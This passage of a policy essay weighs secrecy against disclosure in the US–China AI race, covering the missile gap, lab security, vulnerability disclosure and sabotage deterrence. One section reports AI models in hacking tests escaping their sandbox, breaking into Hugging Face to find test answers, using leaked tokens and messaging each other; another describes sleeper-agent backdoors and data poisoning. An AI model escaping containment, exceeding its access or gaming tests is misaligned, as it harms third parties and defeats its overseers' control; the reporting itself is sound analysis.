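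*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA internal history, traces how the estimates went wrong. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country had begun mass production of these missiles, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June. They doubted the pace because the Soviets were running fewer tests than expected. But they assumed that a country still testing a missile meant to deploy it in large numbers, and they calculated how many one or two factories could make. The table compares the resulting forecast, from early 1960, with the number of Soviet launchers that analysts later established.

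| Middle of | Main US forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

The Soviets had decided to build only a few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better design. American analysts didn't know this, and politicians were already citing higher estimates. In 1959 the secretary of defence had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, made the predicted gap a theme of his attacks on the Eisenhower administration.

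On January 29, 1960, CIA director Allen Dulles defended the new forecast before a hostile closed session of two Senate committees. He said the agency didn't know how many Soviet missiles had failed before launch. Although the briefing was top secret, Senator Stuart Symington couldn't tell whether Dulles didn't know or didn't want to say, and asked him which it was. Dulles replied that some of the sources on failures were highly sensitive, but that the agency had little information on this point.

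Within a week of the hearing, the head of the CIA's missile branch told Dulles that nobody had identified any Soviet launch sites for these missiles. In April an interagency group concluded that the test range was the only operational site. These findings cast serious doubt on the forecast, but they were secret, so voters could not consider them that November.

By September 1961 the agencies' estimates of current Soviet strength ranged from "a few" launchers to 125, according to a memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Then new evidence, including photographs from the first spy satellites, settled most of the argument. Many suspected sites turned out to have no long-range missile bases. The agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and confirmed that the Soviets had a much larger force of shorter-range missiles aimed mostly at Europe. They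 forecast 75 to 125 long-range launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented again and predicted about 250.

American secrecy made the original error harder to correct, though it did not cause it. Journalists and independent scientists could see the alarming conclusion but not how little evidence supported it. Soviet officials had hidden their programme well, and even people who could read all the American evidence got the answer wrong. The Air Force, which had an interest in a larger American missile force, gave the higher forecasts from the same evidence.

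Officials protected little from Khrushchev by keeping quiet about the weakness of their evidence, and they kept Americans from learning that the fear of a large Soviet missile force might be groundless. The strongest objection to openness here is that admitting the CIA had found no launch sites would have revealed what it had missed and shown Khrushchev that his concealment was working. But he knew how few missiles he had, and he could read in American newspapers that senators feared hundreds, so he already knew that his bluff had worked.

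### Is the AI race another missile gap?

People who doubt that China is close behind in AI can fairly point to this history. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile strength for strategic advantage, and companies that sell models have commercial reasons to claim they have caught up, as DeepSeek's claims about V4 Pro suggest. Estimates of what a rival could build are also easily mistaken for predictions of what it will build. In January 1960 the new defence secretary explained that the Soviet threat looked smaller because analysts now asked what the Soviets intended to do. Counting China's chips raises the same problem, because China may have enough for an enormous training run but use them for something else.

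The comparison with the missile gap fails for released models. Anyone with enough computing power can check a claim about GLM-5.2, so a false estimate shouldn't last four years as the missile forecast did. The published American tests also show China behind, whereas the missile gap was a fear that the Soviets were ahead. Public tests can therefore correct complacency as well as panic. Zelikow and colleagues worried about complacency in 2024, writing that many Americans wrongly assumed the United States had a large lead.

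An estimate that a rival is "months behind" in AI is also less definite than a count of missile launchers. Analysts could count Soviet launchers in satellite images, but the size of an AI gap depends on which tasks the testers choose. A country could trail on average while leading in the one ability that matters in a war.

Analysts are still in roughly Dulles's position when they judge China's unreleased models, military projects or intentions. Chinese companies could also stop releasing weights, and much of the public evidence about them would then go out of date within months.

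### Publishing only the convenient findings

Defenders of secrecy can reply that a government that publishes only some of its assessments will choose the flattering ones. When CAISI released its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that the tests had left out DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2. CAISI's summary also claimed that DeepSeek's models cost more to use, based on one American model that was 35 per cent cheaper on average at similar performance.

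CAISI's later work was harder to dismiss as advertising. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It had committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which the Chinese model did well. Officials could still withhold a whole report, however. The centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't tell whether its latest results would please or embarrass anybody.

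Evidence from spies is riskier to publish. *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024) describes how the Biden administration released selected intelligence, including findings about Serbian and Russian troop movements that officials had edited to obscure their sources. So a government can publish a finding and still protect the spy. The White House asked for individual facts rather than whole reports, and released only what analysts held with high confidence. But the same officials chose which facts would help their policy. Critics recalled that in 1983 American officials misleadingly released intelligence to support the claim that Soviet forces knew Korean Air Lines Flight 007 was a civilian airliner when they shot it down. They also cited the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. In February 2022, when a reporter asked the State Department's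 spokesman for evidence that Russia was planning a propaganda film with fake victims, he only repeated the claim.

If CAISI misreports a test of GLM-5.2, a university can rerun it, but nobody outside government can check an intercepted telephone call that way. This doesn't justify complete silence, but officials who publish conclusions from secret evidence should do so on a regular schedule, whether or not the news is welcome, and say how confident they are and which agencies disagree. In 1961, footnotes to the secret estimate recorded the Air Force's dissent. Officials could publish similar footnotes to show the public that experts disagree without naming any sources.

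Officials who published their estimates of rivals' AI would still have to hide which signs they watch and where their intelligence has gaps. They would also risk reassuring a rival when an estimate is wrong. If a Chinese laboratory has secretly caught up and Washington announces that China is eight months behind, Beijing learns that its progress has gone undetected. Officials can't withhold only the mistaken estimates, because they don't know which ones are mistaken. They have to decide whether outside criticism would catch enough errors to justify that risk. After the missile gap, when US estimates overstated Soviet missile strength, it is hard to be confident that a closed circle of analysts would catch such errors alone.

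## Security weaknesses inside AI laboratories

The case for secrecy is stronger for a weakness in an American laboratory's defences than for an estimate of Chinese AI. A hacker who learns of the weakness can exploit it the same day, whereas Beijing learns mostly about American spying from the estimate.

### What a rival could gain

The most valuable thing to steal is probably the weights of an unreleased model. A thief who waits for the public release stays months behind, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) pointed out, but one who copies an internal model catches up at once. CAISI estimates that Chinese developers trail by about eight months, which gives a rough idea of how much they would gain from such a copy. They would also save the cost of training, which was approaching $1 billion for the largest models in 2025. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased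 Models is a National Security Priority* added that Chinese companies could then get around some American limits on chip exports by training smaller, cheaper models to imitate the stolen one, a process called distillation.

Spies want AI laboratories' methods as well as their models, because a stolen model doesn't show them how to build the next one. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design models. This kind of theft is hard to notice, because another laboratory that suddenly adopts the same method may have thought of it independently.

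An intruder could also alter a model instead of copying it. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that pass safety tests and then misbehave when a particular trigger appears, and in 2023 others manipulated a model's answers with as few as 100 doctored training examples. If a laboratory uses a corrupted model to help train its successor, the damage can spread to the successor. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that, according to some national security professionals, China might watch until an American laboratory is close to a breakthrough, steal what it needs, and then sabotage the laboratory's further work.

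### Flaws and findings

If an inspector finds that the keypad on a laboratory's server room still has the manufacturer's default code, nobody should publish that until someone changes the code. A report saying only that the laboratory is careless about who enters its buildings would be much less useful to a spy, and a foreign intelligence service has probably reached the same conclusion already.

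Some findings are harder to classify, such as a ranking of laboratories by security, which contains no specific flaw but which a thief could use to choose a target. A general finding may also encourage criminals who had assumed that AI companies were well defended. These are reasons to leave out the laboratories' names, but they don't justify hiding the findings.

Anthropic separated information that might help competitors from information that would help attackers when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in other people's software, and more than 99 per cent of them were still unfixed, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). That figure may have hurried competitors' research, but it didn't help anyone break into anything. Anthropic gave the model to about 40 organisations that could start repairs, according to Infosecurity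 Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

### Coordinated disclosure

Programmers have dealt with unfixed flaws for decades, and their usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and sets or agrees a time limit, often 90 days. The researcher publishes the flaw after the company has sent customers a fix, but may publish it when the time runs out even if the company has done nothing. This keeps the flaw secret while it is most dangerous, without letting the company use the secrecy to put off fixing it.

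The US government invites outsiders to report flaws in its own websites and systems so that agencies can repair them "before adversaries can cause harm", according to *VDP Platform 2022 Annual Report Showcases Platform's Success*, published by CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity. In 2023 outsiders sent 7,058 reports through CISA's shared platform. Of these, 1,094 were valid, and agencies fixed 872 flaws, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record.

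AI is straining the system for handling software flaws. Companies and researchers published 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Google research summarised in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). In response, the White House set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle under Executive Order 14409, which also created the model reviews. Gold Eagle checks reports of flaws that AI has found, removes duplicates and passes the rest to the software's makers through coordinated disclosure, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to repair first.

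Coordinated disclosure suits flaws in software that many organisations use, because every customer has to install the fix. When a flaw is in one laboratory's own arrangements, such as the keypad, only that laboratory has to act, so a private report may be enough. Publication after the repair mainly helps other laboratories avoid the same mistake.

### How long a flaw should stay secret

Keeping a flaw secret doesn't prevent a rival from finding it independently. This risk can be compared with the risk of publishing by estimating how long the rival could use the flaw. If, for example, a rival that hasn't yet found the flaw has a 10 per cent chance of finding it at the start of each month, the chance that it knows about the flaw in month n is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 10 per cent in the first month, 19 per cent in the second and about 27 per cent in the third. The rival can use the flaw until the laboratory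 fixes it, so adding the chances for each month before the fix gives the average number of months for which the rival can use it.

| Months to fix in secret | Average months of use | Chance the rival finds it before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 27% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 34% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 41% |
| 6 | 1.78 | 47% |

Now suppose somebody publishes the flaw on the first day. The embarrassed laboratory fixes it in one month, but the rival can use it for that whole month. If a secret fix would have taken six months, publishing is better, because secrecy would have given the rival an expected 1.78 months of use. Secrecy is better if the fix would have taken three months, since the expected use falls to 0.56 months. The rival's expected use is the same either way when a secret fix takes somewhere between four and five months.

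Publication helps in this example only because it makes the laboratory hurry. If the laboratory fixed the flaw in one month without any publicity, the rival would get 0.1 months of use on average, a tenth of what publishing would give it. So anyone who wants to keep a flaw secret should be able to say what else will make the laboratory hurry, such as the time limit in coordinated disclosure.

The answer also depends on the assumed 10 per cent monthly chance that someone else finds the flaw, and nobody knows the true figure for a real flaw. At 5 per cent, six months of secrecy leads to an expected 0.97 months of exposure, about the same as publishing. The monthly chance should rise as AI models get better at finding flaws, which should make long secrecy harder to defend.

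A leading AI laboratory may be right to assume that a rival will use a published flaw immediately, because it is an unusually attractive target. Google had seen attackers use only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, but most flaws are in products that few attackers care about. When an AI research agent found a serious flaw in software for controlling computers remotely, one group of attackers was using it within four days of publication and five more within a week.

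Months of use are a poor measure of harm if the rival can copy a model's weights the first time it gets in. The last column matters more for that kind of flaw. Over six months of secrecy, the rival has a 47 per cent chance of getting in, whereas publication on the first day would make the theft almost certain. A flaw that leads straight to the weights should therefore stay secret until the laboratory has fixed it or disconnected the system, even if the laboratory is slow.

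General weaknesses, by contrast, can take years to repair. Harris and Harris noted that moving production of data centre parts out of China would take years. A rival with a 10 per cent chance of finding a weakness each month has a 92 per cent chance of finding it within two years, so keeping it secret for that long gives little protection.

### When the government wants to keep the flaw

Governments sometimes don't want a flaw fixed because their own spies are using it. According to *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026), the United States was among the earliest and most prolific users of flaws that a product's maker didn't know about. Some of these flaws were so dangerous that the National Security Agency's (NSA) own hackers wanted to warn the maker.

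U.S. agencies now settle such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity. Under it, agencies should disclose a newly discovered flaw unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

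A board drawn from several agencies decides whether to disclose each flaw. The case for disclosure depends on how widely people use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the flaw, how much damage the enemy could do and whether the maker can fix it. The board weighs this against the flaw's value to American spies, police and soldiers. It also considers how companies and foreign allies would react if they learned that Washington had known about the flaw.

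These criteria include much the same considerations as the invented example, but add the government's own use of the flaw, which matters for AI. Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in software that both American and Chinese laboratories use to manage their data centres. If it kept the flaw secret, it could use it to watch the Chinese laboratories, but the American ones would remain vulnerable to anyone else who found it.

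The latest available count covers fiscal year 2023, when agencies disclosed 39 flaws. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws they had reviewed in earlier years and reconsidered, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The office could not report how many of the 39 the makers later fixed, because the agencies don't collect that information.

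The US government's count of 39 zero-day vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 was the first of its kind, and it got little notice when Senator Ron Wyden published it, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The law also requires a classified report to the congressional intelligence committees, with the number of flaws that agencies submitted for review and the number they kept out of the review process. Without those figures, the public can't tell what share of the flaws agencies disclosed. The 39 would be about 87 per cent of the total if agencies considered 45 flaws, but less than 10 per cent if they considered 400.

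Beijing would seem to gain little from knowing how many flaws US agencies keep secret. It surely assumes that the NSA keeps some, and the total would not show which products to repair. Under the four-premise test, the government could probably publish this number. Healey and Daniel argued that the coming surge of flaws found by AI demands changes to the process, and publishing the total would at least let outsiders see whether agencies were keeping more flaws.

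### Reports that named weaknesses in public

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a scale of five security levels for AI laboratories. A laboratory at level 1 can keep out hobbyists, and one at level 5 can resist the most capable attackers in the world, with precautions comparable to those around nuclear weapons. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), RAND also found that companies may need government help to prevent determined states from stealing model weights. Rivals such as China could learn little about any one company from the scale, but critics and customers could use it to ask each company which level it had reached.

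Google partly disclosed its level of security in 2025, when it stated in the documentation for its Gemini 2.5 model that it had aligned with RAND's level 2. Chinese hackers could infer that Google did not claim to be ready for the most capable of them, but they had probably guessed that already. AI Frontiers argued that the gap between level 2 and level 5 might persist because level 5 would be too expensive for any single company, and because some of the work, such as repairing software that every laboratory uses, would benefit competitors just as much. If that is right, someone outside the companies has to fund the work or require it, and neither Congress nor the public can do so without knowing that the gap exists.

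Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, were much blunter in their 2025 report. They spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff and former special forces soldiers. They concluded that all the leading American laboratories "are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has sources inside them. They blacked out many details in the published report. A former executive of a Pentagon technology office told them that legislators would want to shut the work down if they knew how compromised one laboratory might be, and the report does not name that laboratory. They also randomised the length of the blacked-out passages, which removes one of the clues that Klein warned about.

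If Harris and Harris's main conclusion is true, Beijing already knows it. If it is false, publishing it gives the companies reason to complain but doesn't show Chinese hackers a way in. Either way, hiding the conclusion would have kept it mostly from Americans. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that laboratories were cracking down on staff they suspected of talking to the US government, which would leave American officials knowing less than Chinese spies.

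The redactions removed evidence along with the details, and most of the interviewees are anonymous, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust the two authors. A cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, would at least let them prove later what the hidden passages said. The companies have done little to settle the matter. After Gladstone's earlier warnings, Google DeepMind told The Washington Times (2024) that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

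Harris and Harris wrote that most leading laboratories had improved their security somewhat since the earlier report. They did not show that publicity was the cause. But a former OpenAI researcher, who admitted he had no direct knowledge, guessed that the company's leaders expected at most a minor penalty for bad security and were much more afraid of falling behind. If he was right, keeping general weaknesses secret would remove one of the few pressures on them to improve security.

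### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some of their safeguards and put them in a "sandbox", an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), they were looking for answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report told Fortune that the intruder "wasn't trying to break things".

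There had been warnings for weeks. On May 26, models reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed instances of this around that time. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the hacking tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that models had taken control of software that supplied them with program files. The responders took the software offline that day and privately reported the flaw to its maker, JFrog, on July 6. OpenAI described these events in a technical report in August.

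The report to JFrog was proper coordinated disclosure, and OpenAI moved quickly without needing publicity. But it restarted the tests on July 7, and by July 9 the models had escaped through a different flaw in the same software. OpenAI had blocked one flaw without recognizing the general problem, that its models kept looking for ways out and were passing messages to one another. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of those messages at the time.

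The important delay happened inside OpenAI, and there is no sign that fear of China caused it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described it as a failure to act. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also claimed that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

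In May, the models had used six Hugging Face login tokens that users had carelessly left in public. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but models used more tokens of the same kind in July. If OpenAI had privately warned Hugging Face in May, the company might have searched for exposed tokens and cancelled them, and the warning would not have alerted rivals.

Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the company had already contained the intrusion and informed the police. Organisations often keep quiet at this stage for fear of alerting the attacker. The announcement alerted OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. On July 20 the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were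 probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI would most likely have contacted Hugging Face anyway, since it had found Hugging Face's credentials among its models' files, but the public announcement let it make the connection sooner.

OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach on July 21, one day after making the connection. Speaking so early carried some risk, because OpenAI was still shutting down the affected models and found another copy to disable on July 29. Its first account named GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned a more capable unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A detailed chronology followed five weeks later, after OpenAI had worked with JFrog on the repairs. It identified one affected company only as "Organization 1".

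A foreign intelligence service could learn from the August report how loosely OpenAI had run its research network and what sort of model it had been building, and criminals got an account of how a team of AI agents breaks into a company. But OpenAI had started to rebuild the network by then, and other laboratories that run similar tests could check whether their own models were getting out. OpenAI also let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the models' behaviour and publish their own findings, so readers did not have to rely on the company alone.

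OpenAI was much slower to speak after the 2023 intrusion, which the public did not hear about until a year later. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, and silence may have spared the company some embarrassment. But during that year, other laboratories had no warning that somebody was after their research methods. In both cases the company chose when to speak, and the US review framework apparently has no rule on reporting such incidents.

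## Plans to sabotage rival AI projects

A government that plans to exploit a flaw in a rival's systems needs the flaw to stay open, so it can't disclose it, as a laboratory can after repairing a flaw in its own systems. If Washington announced that its spies could reach the network on which a Chinese company trains its models, the company's engineers would cut off that access, perhaps the same day.

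All four premises of the argument for secrecy hold here. The Chinese company doesn't know about the access, or it would have closed it already. If it found out, it could close the access at once, which would destroy the whole value of the plan. An edited announcement would be no safer if the engineers could still work out from it where to look. The Stuxnet worm, which wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, also depended on the operators not knowing why their machines kept failing.

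But some strategists want states to threaten sabotage openly to deter others from racing for the most powerful AI, since a threat can only deter governments that know about it.

### How threats could restrain a race

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The paper proposes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

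*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning in reply to critics. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might invent new weapons so quickly that it could dominate every other state, and perhaps even disarm a nuclear power. An American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. The most plausible route to this position is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, or produce a system that nobody controls.

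Other states would therefore want to stop a recursion, and Hendrycks and Khoja believed that the strongest ones could. The data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that expects its rivals to wreck a recursion has less reason to start one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage that could begin with cyberattacks or the corruption of a model and end with the destruction of data centres. It treats deterrence by sabotage as a possible default that needs no treaty. This deterrence would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to sabotage it.

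The deterrent effect depends on how likely the rival thinks successful sabotage is. Suppose a government would spend $100 billion on a project and values success at $1,000 billion. If sabotage would cost it only the project, it should go ahead unless it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 90 per cent. If an attack would also do $500 billion of other damage, a chance above 60 per cent is enough to deter it. Now suppose American hackers have a way in that would work 95 per cent of the time, but the rival doesn't know about it and puts the chance at 30 per cent. The rival goes ahead in either case, and the Americans must then launch an attack that a believable threat might have made unnecessary.

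The 90 per cent case is close to an objection that three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, raised in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They pointed out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that threats would help even against a rival who ignored them. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and everyone else could take its refusal to negotiate as a warning of its intentions. This may be true, but slowing a determined rival would achieve much less than preventing the race.

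### When states reveal what they can do

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but a rogue American general attacks before the Soviets have announced it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, by the political scientists Green and Long (2017), uses the film to introduce a worse problem that real governments have. The Soviets could have announced their machine without weakening it, but many modern weapons work only because the enemy hasn't noticed one of his own weaknesses. For example, a way of disabling missiles electronically may stop working once the enemy understands it. Green and Long call such weapons clandestine capabilities. A government can claim to have one without giving details, but the other side may not believe it.

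Green and Long argued in *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article in the journal International Security, that states in long peacetime rivalries sometimes gain more by revealing clandestine military capabilities than by hiding them. Most scholars had assumed that states always hide them. Long explained the two main conditions in a 2021 International Security podcast, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*. A state should be more willing to reveal a capability if it has other ways to do the same job, and if the adversary would need a long time to fix the weakness it exploits. The table applies these conditions to AI sabotage.

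| | Rival could repair it quickly | Rival would need years |
|---|---|---|
| **The only way to do the job** | Hide: a single hidden route into a laboratory's network | Unclear: a rival's dependence on one foreign supplier |
| **One of several ways** | Unclear: one stolen password among many | Reveal: the exposure of large data centres to missiles |

In the 1960s the US Navy could track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. It guarded this secret closely because it had few other ways to get such good warning of a major war and feared that the Soviets could easily make their submarines quieter. Then John Walker's spy ring inside the navy gave the secret away. The Soviets built missiles with a much longer range, which let the submarines stay close to home under the protection of their own forces. By the 1980s the Americans had regained some of their tracking ability and discussed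 it openly, including in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines even if they knew a lot about American methods. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that the "mountain" of American military industry was too high to climb.

A government gives away nothing by threatening a missile strike on a data centre or an embargo on chips, because everyone knows these methods exist. But it can't safely describe the quiet, reversible kinds of sabotage, which are least likely to start a war, because if the rival learned of them and closed them off, only the violent threats would remain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously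 unstable. Avoiding that danger is a reason to keep covert methods secret that is unrelated to winning the race.

A state in a crisis may be tempted to stop a training run by revealing its access. In Long's view, this seldom works unless the state can lock in a political gain, because the adversary can back down, repair the weaknesses it has just learned about and return to the dispute two years later. An AI company might return in a few months. Washington would need to get something lasting during the pause, such as a signed limit with inspections. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* describes three situations in which a state might still reveal a secret capability in a crisis, including when this could substitute for military action.

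There are ways to show a capability while keeping the method secret. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long, suggested revealing just enough about a weapon to convince others of what it can do, while withholding the technical data. In the 1980s the Americans apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked but fed them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth aircraft. Holmes also warned that a weapon nobody has practised with may fail when needed.

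The ability to sabotage an AI project is harder to demonstrate to a rival than air power. A government can fly a stealth aircraft past foreign officials, but it can demonstrate its access to a laboratory only by breaking something, and the laboratory's engineers will then look for the cause. Hendrycks and Khoja nevertheless consider minor early attacks a useful way to warn a rival that it has crossed a line.

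### What critics doubt about the threat

To know when to attack each other's AI projects, Washington and Beijing must be able to see how far those projects have got. Arnold doubts that they can. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* sets out his two worries. A state might miss the signs that its rival is about to gain a dominant position, or it might mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it needlessly. Arnold's own proposal to make high-risk models state secrets would make both errors more likely, since a Chinese analyst can learn less about a laboratory whose methods are classified. The missile gap shows how a needless attack could happen. If the American government had promised to strike when the Soviets had 100 long-range launchers, its forecasts could have led it to do so in 1961, when they had four.

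Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that poor intelligence makes conflict more likely, but said this is true of any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that frightened governments may attack even without such a doctrine. Karl Mueller made a similar point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argued that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so even a false belief that it will soon be able to disarm them could lead to war. But a government that has publicly promised to act on certain signs will find it harder to wait for better evidence when it thinks it sees them.

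Critics also object that nobody knows exactly what would set off an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney contrasted MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. David Abecassis argued in *Refining MAIM*, published by MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond when someone crosses it. He also worried that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond.

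Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a huge fleet of AI systems building the next generation by themselves is a clear enough line, and that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They added that vague threats often work. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. Judges also enforce vague legal standards, such as the requirement that people be "reasonable".

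The power grid is weak evidence, because hostile states may have had other reasons to leave it alone. The comparison with law is also imperfect, since two nuclear powers have no judge to settle what "reasonable" meant after a dispute. The line may also blur if a company hands its research over to AI gradually, because there may never be a day on which it obviously starts a recursion. Still, the critics ask for more precision than deterrence usually has, and Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to keep talking about where the line lies.

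The hardest disagreement is about escalation. Rehman and colleagues called the threat to sabotage others' AI "unilateral and coercive" and feared premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance, and compared sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want states to agree on a ladder of steps so that a small act of sabotage doesn't look like the start of a war. Mueller noted that victims may be unable to tell who carried out a covert attack, which weakens any threat to punish the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM works by stopping the project, so the victim doesn't need to know who did it. This is a reasonable answer about stopping a project, but it doesn't address escalation, because a victim who is unsure who attacked may retaliate against the wrong country.

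Others would rather make sabotage less useful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and assurance to threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, ask states not to harden their projects so much that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. The two sides disagree about whether a well-protected laboratory reassures rivals or alarms them. If it alarms them, a government that fixes every weakness in its laboratories undermines the regime meant to keep it safe.

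### What inspectors would learn

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats will eventually lead to agreements with inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explained why states so often refuse inspections. They modelled two states, one that might secretly arm and one that watches it. An agreement spares them an arms race or a war, and the watching state can use that saving to reward the other for keeping its word.

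Let λ be the chance that cheating produces the weapon within a given period, G the weapon's value to the cheater compared with getting caught, k the cost of cheating, and τ the chance that the watcher detects a failed attempt. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the agreement can deter cheating if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, because the other side finds out either when the weapon appears or when its monitors notice the attempt. Suppose λ is 10 per cent, G is 100, k is 2 and S is 15. The right side is then 8, and the monitors need at least a 48 per cent chance of noticing. If the weapon is worth 130 to the cheater instead of 100, the monitors need at least a 70 per cent chance.

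Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. There is also a security requirement, under which the monitors must not learn so much that the watching state would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. If monitors can reach 48 per cent only by entering rooms that show them how to destroy the site, no agreement will satisfy both states.

Iraq is their starkest example. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, and this failure contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which they could count using ordinary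 espionage.

Satellites can see large data centres and their heat, as they can with warships, so a limit on the number or size of data centres might need few inspectors. A limit on what companies do inside them would be far harder to check, because from the outside a dangerous training run may look like any other. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe placed AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so entangled that checking compliance would expose both military and economic secrets. They suggested that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or watermarks that others can verify.

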